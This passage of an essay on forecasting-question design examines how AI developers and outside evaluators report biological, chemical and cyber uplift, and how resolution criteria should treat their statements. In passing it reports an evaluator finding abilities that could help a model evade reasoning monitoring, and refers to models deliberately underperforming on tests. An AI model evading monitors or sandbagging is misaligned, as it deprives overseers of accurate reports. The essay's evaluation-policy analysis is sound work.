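A developer can also change its risk assessment when the model's abilities have not changed. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible" in its second risk report. Anthropic had found that its biological filters had been off for 11 months on platforms used by about 50,000 contractors. It reviewed the flagged conversations and found no clearly worrying misuse, but now thought it more likely that similar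 gaps existed elsewhere. A forecaster would be wrong to treat the new rating as evidence of greater uplift, because the change came from a finding about safeguards.

Some relevant statements appear outside system cards. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* describes a September 2026 report on misuse in which Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had not been capable enough to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, and that this was no longer true of its newer models. A question limited to system cards would miss this statement, which is one of Anthropic's clearest on help for experts. The 2025 precaution over Opus 4 was about people with less skill, so the statement doesn't show that the precaution was mistaken.

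### How far outsiders can check cyber and chemical claims

Outsiders can check cyber findings better than biological ones, because nobody can safely publish a dangerous biological protocol for others to try. Irregular reports that Astra found several zero-days (software flaws the makers didn't know about) in widely used programs and mobile devices. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports two more from one of its own benchmarks. Both organisations say they are disclosing the flaws so that the makers can fix them. Once a maker publishes a fix, other researchers can confirm that the flaw was real and judge how serious it was.

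Even a published fix won't show whether Astra worked without human guidance, how often it failed, or whether a skilled attacker would have found the same flaw without Astra. The last question doesn't affect the Critical rating, which concerns what the model can do alone.

Irregular and OpenAI describe Astra's limits differently. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires success against hardened systems, meaning those with strong defences, and OpenAI says that in its own expert-led tests Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular judged that offensive use of Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The companies may have tested different targets with different tools, or may define "hardened" differently. Either way, a question about whether an outside evaluator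 confirmed Astra's Critical rating should not resolve YES on Irregular's report.

Cyber evaluators also have a steady supply of new test material. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test built from known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had memorized some of them in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws that became public more recently. In biology, a comparable test requires someone to do new experiments or share unpublished data, as OpenAI's partners did for the protein tests.

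UK AISI's section of the Astra card is of limited use for a cyber question because it covers monitorability, which is how well people can detect misconduct by reading the model's reasoning. UK AISI found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but it had limited time, did not test whether Astra succeeds in evading monitoring, and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. It also found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing in long simulated cyber tasks. If this continues, outside cyber evaluators will find it harder to tell whether Astra failed at a task or chose not to complete it.

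Chemical weapons have the least outside evidence. The SecureBio results in the Astra card are all biological, and the Active Site trial involved no chemistry. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological attacks could be more severe, and it also uses the results as its indicator for chemical capability. Skill at troubleshooting virology experiments is weak evidence for or against skill at chemical synthesis, though prioritizing biology may be a sensible way to allocate effort. Anthropic's CB thresholds also cover both kinds of weapon, so a finding that a model has CB-1 capabilities doesn't show whether the chemical or the biological evidence was decisive. If a question about chemical uplift resolved on OpenAI's High designation for Astra, its outcome would depend on four sets of questions about biology.

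## Writing question text that refers to an attestation

Question writers decide which organisations, documents and phrases count, and how the question resolves if nobody publishes anything, though they can't get evaluators better access or stop a developer from editing a report. If a writer adopts a developer's label without checking what it covers, a question about chemical weapons can end up depending on biology tests.

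### A published statement or the underlying fact

A question about what an evaluator will publish is easier to resolve than one about whether a model helps novices. Whichever the writer chooses, the title and criteria should be about the same thing.

A platform can run one question about whether an evaluator will report uplift and a companion question about whether the uplift exists. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a paper on forecasting tournaments, recommends a portfolio in which some questions resolve rigorously but may not matter much, and others clearly matter but are hard to resolve. If the forecast were 5% for the evaluator's report and 40% for the uplift itself, readers would learn that forecasters think uplift is fairly likely but don't expect an evaluator to report it.

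### Named evaluators and their own documents

A list of named evaluators is easy to apply but goes out of date. *Will a Western frontier AI lab confirm an instance of unprompted strategic*, a question about whether AI models deliberately do badly on tests, accepts confirmation from four named auditors between February 2026 and the end of 2027. One of them is the "US AI Safety Institute", which the US government renamed CAISI in June 2025. A sensible resolver would accept CAISI, but adding "or its successor" to the question would prevent a dispute.

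If a question accepts any independent evaluator, new evaluators can qualify, but the resolver has to investigate their ownership, funding and veto rights, often without seeing the contracts. It is easier to name the likely evaluators in the question and accept others only if their own reports document their independence, so that unlisted evaluators can supply the evidence themselves.

The writer must also decide whether the question should refer to the evaluator's own document or to the developer's account of it. A paraphrase can omit the sentence that a question depends on. OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's work on Astra, for example, contained no overall judgement. Other system cards stay closer to the evaluator's words. Anthropic printed a summary of Apollo Research's work on Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo "co-wrote and endorsed", and also quoted UK AISI's conclusions at length. A writer could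 accept such passages if the card makes clear that the evaluator wrote or approved them. Accepting only the evaluator's own publications is stricter, and it lets the resolver read caveats that the developer might have cut.

Even an evaluator that favours publication may not always publish a full report. SecureBio plans to keep releasing its own reports "when necessary and helpful", and sometimes issues a shorter assessment statement instead. The criteria should therefore accept a document of any length that the evaluator publishes under its own name, provided it contains the required information.

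### Which phrases qualify

Some words in these documents have both an ordinary and a technical meaning. In April 2026 SecureBio called GPT-5.5's potential to help experts with planning "a critical biosecurity consideration". In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Critical is a formal rating, and OpenAI promises to halt further development of any model that reaches it until the company has specified adequate safeguards. SecureBio did not claim that GPT-5.5 had reached that level. A question about the rating should refer to "Critical under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework" and exclude other uses of the word.

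The phrase "significant uplift" is no safer if the question doesn't specify a subject area. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 describes rare transcripts in which the model provided "significant uplift" on making explosives or illegal drugs. A search of system cards for the phrase would find this passage, but it isn't about biology, and Anthropic's own staff did the review.

Writers also have to decide whether hedged statements count. SecureBio wrote that GPT-5.5 "may uplift experienced actors", and in August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a coming model. If such phrases count, a YES means only that someone was worried; excluding them makes a YES more informative but much rarer. Either rule needs examples of wording that would and wouldn't qualify. Criteria that require the word "uplift" would exclude "novices with the model were twice as likely to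 succeed", even though that is clearer than most findings.

The criteria need a separate sentence on precautionary designations. In its system card for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI writes that it is "treating" all three as High in biological and chemical risk, but that none "reach" High in AI self-improvement. Unlike the self-improvement finding, the biological and chemical designation leaves open whether the models have reached the threshold.

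Traders on Manifold's *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production* anticipated part of this problem. One expected developers to publish only something vague, such as that their models had an "extensive capacity to aid" with bioweapons. The question's author replied that this wouldn't be enough, but that an announcement of rigorous experiments showing expert-level knowledge probably would, and considered such an announcement roughly equivalent to Anthropic's ASL-3 or a High rating from OpenAI. Both companies later adopted those levels as a precaution, without claiming that experiments had settled the matter. A forecaster who relied on the author's comparison would not have known whether those announcements counted.

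### Actor, baseline and model version

OpenAI's definition of High covers novices with a basic relevant technical background. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the definition doesn't make clear whether the model must enable 0.01% of them or all of them. A question can avoid this ambiguity by giving a minimum success rate as well as a ratio, since doubling a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still leave almost every novice failing.

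The baseline for OpenAI's High level is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A new model could therefore meet the definition without adding anything to what its competitors already provide. A question about the extra danger from one release needs current models as its baseline, while a question about the total effect of AI needs a baseline of people without language models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* uses the second baseline and reports a 4.16-fold gain in novices' accuracy, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Even "internet only" now needs a definition, because search engines often put an AI-written answer above their results.

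Manifold's *By the end of June 2025, will closed-source LLMs increase access* shows how actor and baseline can both become unclear. It was to resolve YES if a new study found that people with language models got "far easier access" to pandemic agents, meaning a plan that experts judged workable, and NO if a study found little change from the findings of two earlier studies. These criteria didn't cover a moderate improvement. A trader pointed to OpenAI's tests of its o1 models. In one test, graders preferred the model's answers to experts' answers for accuracy 72% of the time, but this compared a model with experts rather than people with a model to people without one. The trader also asked whether uplift for experts would be enough.

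A model's name may not identify what the evaluator tested. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna under the same names, while the July versions stayed in use in Codex and Work. SecureBio ran its capability tests before either set of versions was released. A question about a particular model should give the version or release date and state whether a finding about a helpful-only checkpoint counts.

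### What the document must disclose

ISED proposes that evaluators explain, at a minimum, the purpose of the measurement, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result (including statistical uncertainty), and any conflicts of interest. These recommendations don't specifically include the length of access or a redaction statement. A resolver needs both, because an evaluator could follow all five recommendations even if it tested for only three days and removed an important result.

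Each added requirement makes a YES less likely, so the writer should choose facts that are easy to check and could change how readers interpret the verdict. A resolver can quickly confirm that "the report gives the dates of access", but would have to settle a dispute among specialists to decide whether "the evaluator had adequate access". A minimum testing window of 20 business days would also be easy to check, but no documented window has been that long, so it would exclude almost every assessment.

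### Silence, late reports, disagreement and corrections

If nobody publishes a qualifying statement by the deadline, NO is the correct answer to a question about whether one will be published, even if the reason is that an evaluator refused to judge, as Apollo did. If the question is about the underlying fact, the lack of a statement is a reason to annul the question.

Question writers often overlook the possibility that a source will publish nothing. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had an expert check 100 questions that their software had written. Three needed annulment, two because the named sources never published the required data. The researchers estimate that about 4% of their questions have such flaws, and put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%. They work for FutureSearch, which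 sells forecasting tools, so they have an interest in that comparison.

Evaluators may publish weeks after a model's release, so a deadline based on the publication date is safer than one based on the test date. FutureSearch advises putting the date in the title so that it is still included when someone copies the question without its other details.

If a question asks whether an evaluator has made a particular statement, one qualifying finding is enough for YES, even if another evaluator disagrees. A question writer who wants agreement can require qualifying findings from two evaluators, but should then specify whether both must have tested the same version of the model.

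The resolution criteria should accept corrections in any document from the same organisation, up to a stated date. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 lists four rounds of changes in about a month. Most are tiny, but one narrowed a quoted commitment from "all future models" above a certain ability to "all future frontier models", and a one-word change like that could reverse a resolution. Corrections can also appear first in a different document. Anthropic published the right results for one coding test of Claude Opus 4 in a document about Opus 4.1, and only later fixed them in the original card.

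### Who decides

Metaculus leaves the decision to its administrators by default, but some question writers name other people. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* resolves YES if either "Eliezer or Paul" (the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano) acknowledges that an AI has succeeded. That suits a mathematics contest, where others can check the marks and complain if the judges are wrong. For Manifold's question on pandemic agents, the writer promised to consult two named people if the outcome was unclear and to follow the majority. The writer also disclosed working for SecureBio, though not on evaluations. The arrangement is good, except that the writer alone would decide whether the outcome was unclear.

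Software can help resolve questions, but it needs supervision. Bosse and colleagues found that their agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the source was admissible. Such an agent might find "critical biosecurity" beside the name of an OpenAI model and resolve the question YES. A person took 13 minutes on average to resolve a question carefully. A useful safeguard is to require the resolver, human or software, to quote the qualifying sentence and link to it.

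### The loose draft

This draft accepts any published statement, and its wording resembles that of many real questions.

**Title.** Will anyone report by 31 December 2027 that an AI model gives novices meaningful help with biological weapons?

**Resolution criteria.** This question resolves YES if, between 1 January and 31 December 2027, an AI developer or an outside evaluator publishes a statement that an AI model provides meaningful uplift for biological weapons, or that it reaches a high or critical level of biological risk. The statement doesn't have to use these exact words.

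**Resolution source.** Any public statement, including a system card, a report, a blog post, an interview or a quotation in the news.

**Closing date.** 31 December 2027.

**Default.** NO if the administrators know of no such statement by the closing date.

The title is about novices, but the criteria never mention them. The draft also lacks a baseline and doesn't distinguish findings from precautions.

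### The strict draft

**Title.** Will an independent evaluator report by 31 December 2027 that a specific AI model gives novices substantial biological uplift?

**Resolution criteria.** This question resolves YES if an eligible evaluator publishes a report between 1 January and 31 December 2027 (UTC) that meets all of these conditions:

1. It states as the evaluator's own finding that a model, identified by name and version, makes novices meaningfully, significantly or substantially better at one or more steps in making or spreading a dangerous biological agent. Equivalent wording counts, including a reported doubling of their success rate. Statements that a model "may" or "could" help, or that nobody can rule it out, don't count. Neither do precautionary designations.
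2. The finding is about novices, meaning people with at most an undergraduate degree in a life science and no professional laboratory experience. Findings about experts or about users in general don't count.
3. It states the baseline, which must be people without a language model, and explains how the evaluator made the comparison. A controlled trial isn't necessary.
4. It gives the dates of access, the versions tested, and whether the safeguards were on or off.
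5. It discloses who paid for the work, or that nobody did.
6. It includes a redaction statement, or a statement that nobody removed anything.

Eligible evaluators are SecureBio, UK AISI, CAISI and their successors. Another organisation is eligible if its report documents that no AI developer owns or controls it, that its funding doesn't depend on its findings, and that no developer could veto its conclusions.

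The resolution source is the evaluator's own report, published under its name. A developer's summary or a news article doesn't count. The resolver must quote the qualifying sentence.

The question closes on 31 December 2027. The administrators resolve it by 31 January 2028, using the text of the report as it stands on 14 January 2028. Later corrections do not change the resolution.

**Default.** NO, including when evaluators test no models, decline to judge or publish late. A contrary finding by another evaluator doesn't change a YES.

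Condition 3 accepts expert judgement because requiring a laboratory trial would probably make a YES impossible. A trial of a 2027 model would have to finish within the year. The evaluator must still say what it compared the model with, so that readers can dispute its judgement.

### Testing both drafts on real texts

Before a question opens, its writer can test the criteria on existing documents. The table treats each one as if its publisher had released it in 2027.

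| Text | Loose draft | Strict draft | What the test reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio on GPT-5.5: "a critical biosecurity consideration" | YES, if the resolver treats "critical" as a level of risk | NO | The sentence is about the potential to help experts, and it isn't an OpenAI rating. |
| SecureBio on GPT-5.6 Sol: "meaningful expert uplift" | YES | NO | The finding concerns experts, and SecureBio's post describes no control group. |
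| Apollo Research's declined assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 | NO | NO | Apollo was testing alignment. A similar refusal by a biology evaluator would also produce NO. |
| OpenAI's decision to treat the GPT-5.6 models as High | YES | NO | A precaution resolves the loose draft without a finding of uplift. |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | probably YES | NO | The study has novices, a control group and a large effect, but its main result combines several models. |

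The loose draft's YES on GPT-5.5 would be especially misleading because SecureBio judged in the same report that the model's refusals probably limit uplift for novices, the people named in the question's title. On GPT-5.6 Sol, a resolver who followed the criteria would correctly choose YES, but a forecaster who had read only the title would reasonably feel cheated.

OpenAI's High designation is an even bigger problem, because it makes the loose draft almost certain to resolve YES. OpenAI has applied the designation to the GPT-5.6 models, their August versions and Astra. Unless its policy changes, its next major model will probably receive it too. A forecast of 99% would then show only that people expect OpenAI to release another model.

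### The cost of the strict draft

The strict draft avoids those errors but would miss some real findings. It excludes the novice study in the table because the study's main result isn't about one model, even though the study is better evidence on novices than any expert's impression of a chatbot. Excluding it is defensible when the question is about a specific model, but a platform interested in AI's overall effect should drop the single-model requirement.

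The disclosure requirements are an even bigger obstacle to a YES resolution. If SecureBio had written "novice" instead of "expert" in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict draft would still resolve NO on the post alone, because the post has no baseline, dates of access, funding disclosure or redaction statement. SecureBio's longer technical report might supply them. The standard is achievable, since SecureBio's principles promise most of these disclosures, but an evaluator could report alarming uplift and the question could still resolve NO over a missing line about funding.

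Combining several requirements can make a YES much less likely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Assume, as before, that p = 0.4 (the chance that uplift exists), s = 0.5 and f = 0.05 (the chances of a positive statement with and without uplift). Suppose also that a positive report has a 90% chance of giving the access terms, 60% of disclosing funding, 60% of including a redaction statement and 50% of stating a baseline. If these chances are independent, only about 16% of positive reports meet all four requirements, and the probability of a YES falls from 23% to just under 4%.

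Readers then learn almost nothing from a NO, which lowers the probability of uplift only from 40% to 38%. If true and false findings are equally likely to meet the disclosure requirements, a YES raises the probability to 87%, just as it would without the requirements. The requirements make a YES more convincing only if they screen out careless evaluators. If they cut the false alarm rate among qualifying reports from 5% to 1%, a YES would raise the probability to 97%.

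The writer could recover some of the lost cases by letting evaluators add missing disclosures after they publish. If an evaluator published its finding on time, the criteria might let it add the funding, dates and redaction statement until 14 January 2028, after a standard request from the platform. The evaluator should not be able to add the finding itself or change its conclusions, for example from "expert" to "novice", because forecasters could then suspect that someone had negotiated the outcome.

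FutureSearch suggests another check, reading forecasters' explanations after a question opens. If they are arguing about what the question means instead of what will happen, the criteria are too loose. The loose draft would probably fail this check within a week. Forecasters on the strict draft might spend their time estimating the odds of a funding statement, which would suggest that its requirements have drawn their attention away from AI uplift.

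### A companion question on the fact itself

Neither draft question is about whether a model really gives novices uplift. A third question can cover this if a small panel has the authority to resolve it and evaluators can contribute without publishing their data.

**Title.** Will any AI model released in 2027 at least double novices' success at laboratory work relevant to making a virus?

**Resolution criteria.** Three panellists, named before the question opens, decide by majority whether this is more likely than not for at least one model. None of them may work for an AI developer or an evaluator that receives the form, or forecast on the question. After forecasting closes, the panel sends each evaluator listed in the question the same form for every 2027 model it has tested:

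> Do you judge it more likely than not that this model, with its refusals removed, would at least double the share of novices who complete the three core tasks of the 2025 Active Site trial, compared with novices who have the internet but no language model? Answer YES or NO.

The evaluators sign their answers and attach a statement of their access terms and funding. The panel also considers public evidence and isn't bound by the evaluators' majority view.

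**Resolution source.** The panel's published decision, with its reasons and every evaluator's answer.

**Closing date.** 31 December 2027. The evaluators' answers are due by 31 January 2028 and the panel's decision by 29 February.

**Default.** The platform annuls the question if fewer than two evaluators answer.

The form refers to a public trial so that everyone answers about the same people, tasks and baseline. This makes the evaluators' answers comparable, but not necessarily more accurate. Doubling the control group's 6.6% completion rate would bring it to about 13%. The evaluators don't have to repeat the trial, only give their best judgement of what would happen. An evaluator that is 49% sure and one that is 2% sure both have to answer NO. Asking for a probability would be more informative, but a developer's lawyers may find a one-word answer easier to approve.

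A written NO is much stronger evidence against uplift than silence. Under the same assumptions, silence lowers the probability of uplift only from 40% to about 26%, while a NO from an evaluator whose tests detect real uplift 80% of the time lowers it to about 12%. The 12% figure assumes that the evaluator answers honestly, but an evaluator that hopes to test the developer's next model has the same reason to be lenient on the form as in a report.

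The panel can also handle disagreement more sensibly than a rule that counts votes. If one evaluator answers YES after testing a helpful-only model for a month, and two answer NO after three days with a model that kept refusing, the panel can give the first evaluator's answer more weight and explain why.

Forecasts of the fact would also be more useful to people who plan for outbreaks than forecasts about the wording of a blog post, which nobody could link to outbreak risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a finding of fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the Active Site trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, though this link is speculative.

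### Private confirmation

The question about models that deliberately do badly on tests deals with confidentiality differently. It can resolve YES on "credible private confirmation" from a named developer or auditor, as long as the confirmation is unambiguous, even if the full details stay secret. A question writer could use the same clause for biological uplift. An evaluator that found serious uplift but couldn't publish the finding might then tell the resolver, and the question would resolve correctly instead of defaulting to NO.

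However, the evaluator's contract may forbid the message. METR thinks it is valuable for developers to be able to share technical details with third parties who won't pass them on. A developer that expected its evaluators to brief forecasting platforms would probably tell the evaluators less, which would make later assessments worse.

The resolution could leak the secret too. Only five developers count for that question, so a YES with no public source would prompt people to search for the model responsible. On a prediction market, the secret could leak before the question resolves. Suppose a share that pays $1 on YES costs 20 cents, and an employee of the evaluator knows that a confirmation is coming. The employee could buy shares and get back five times what they paid, and everyone else could tell from the rising price that something had happened. The developer's staff and the resolver would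 have the same advantage.

If a private message settled the question, nobody but the resolver could check who sent it, whether it was genuine and whether it was unambiguous. Forecasters who disputed what OpenAI's High designation meant could at least read OpenAI's words. With a private message, they would have to accept the resolver's interpretation, and so would anyone who later used their scores to judge their skill.

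The question also provides for a private confirmation but not a private denial. Its last condition is unclear, because the question resolves NO if no confirmed instance "is reported" by the deadline, and a message to the resolver may or may not count as a report.

The fixed form avoids most of these problems because the panel publishes the answers. Forecasting closes before the panel sends the form, so nobody can trade on a reply. An evaluator's employees may still know its opinion months earlier, so the platform should bar them from forecasting on the question. Evaluators can ask the developer for permission to answer before the question opens, and the platform can list the evaluators that have it. Some developers will refuse, because even a one-word answer about an unreleased model may be confidential under a contract like OpenAI's.

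If a platform still wants to accept private confirmation, it can require the evaluator to sign a statement giving the model's name and the exact finding, which the platform will publish on a fixed date. If the evaluator won't agree to publication, the platform should not count the confirmation.
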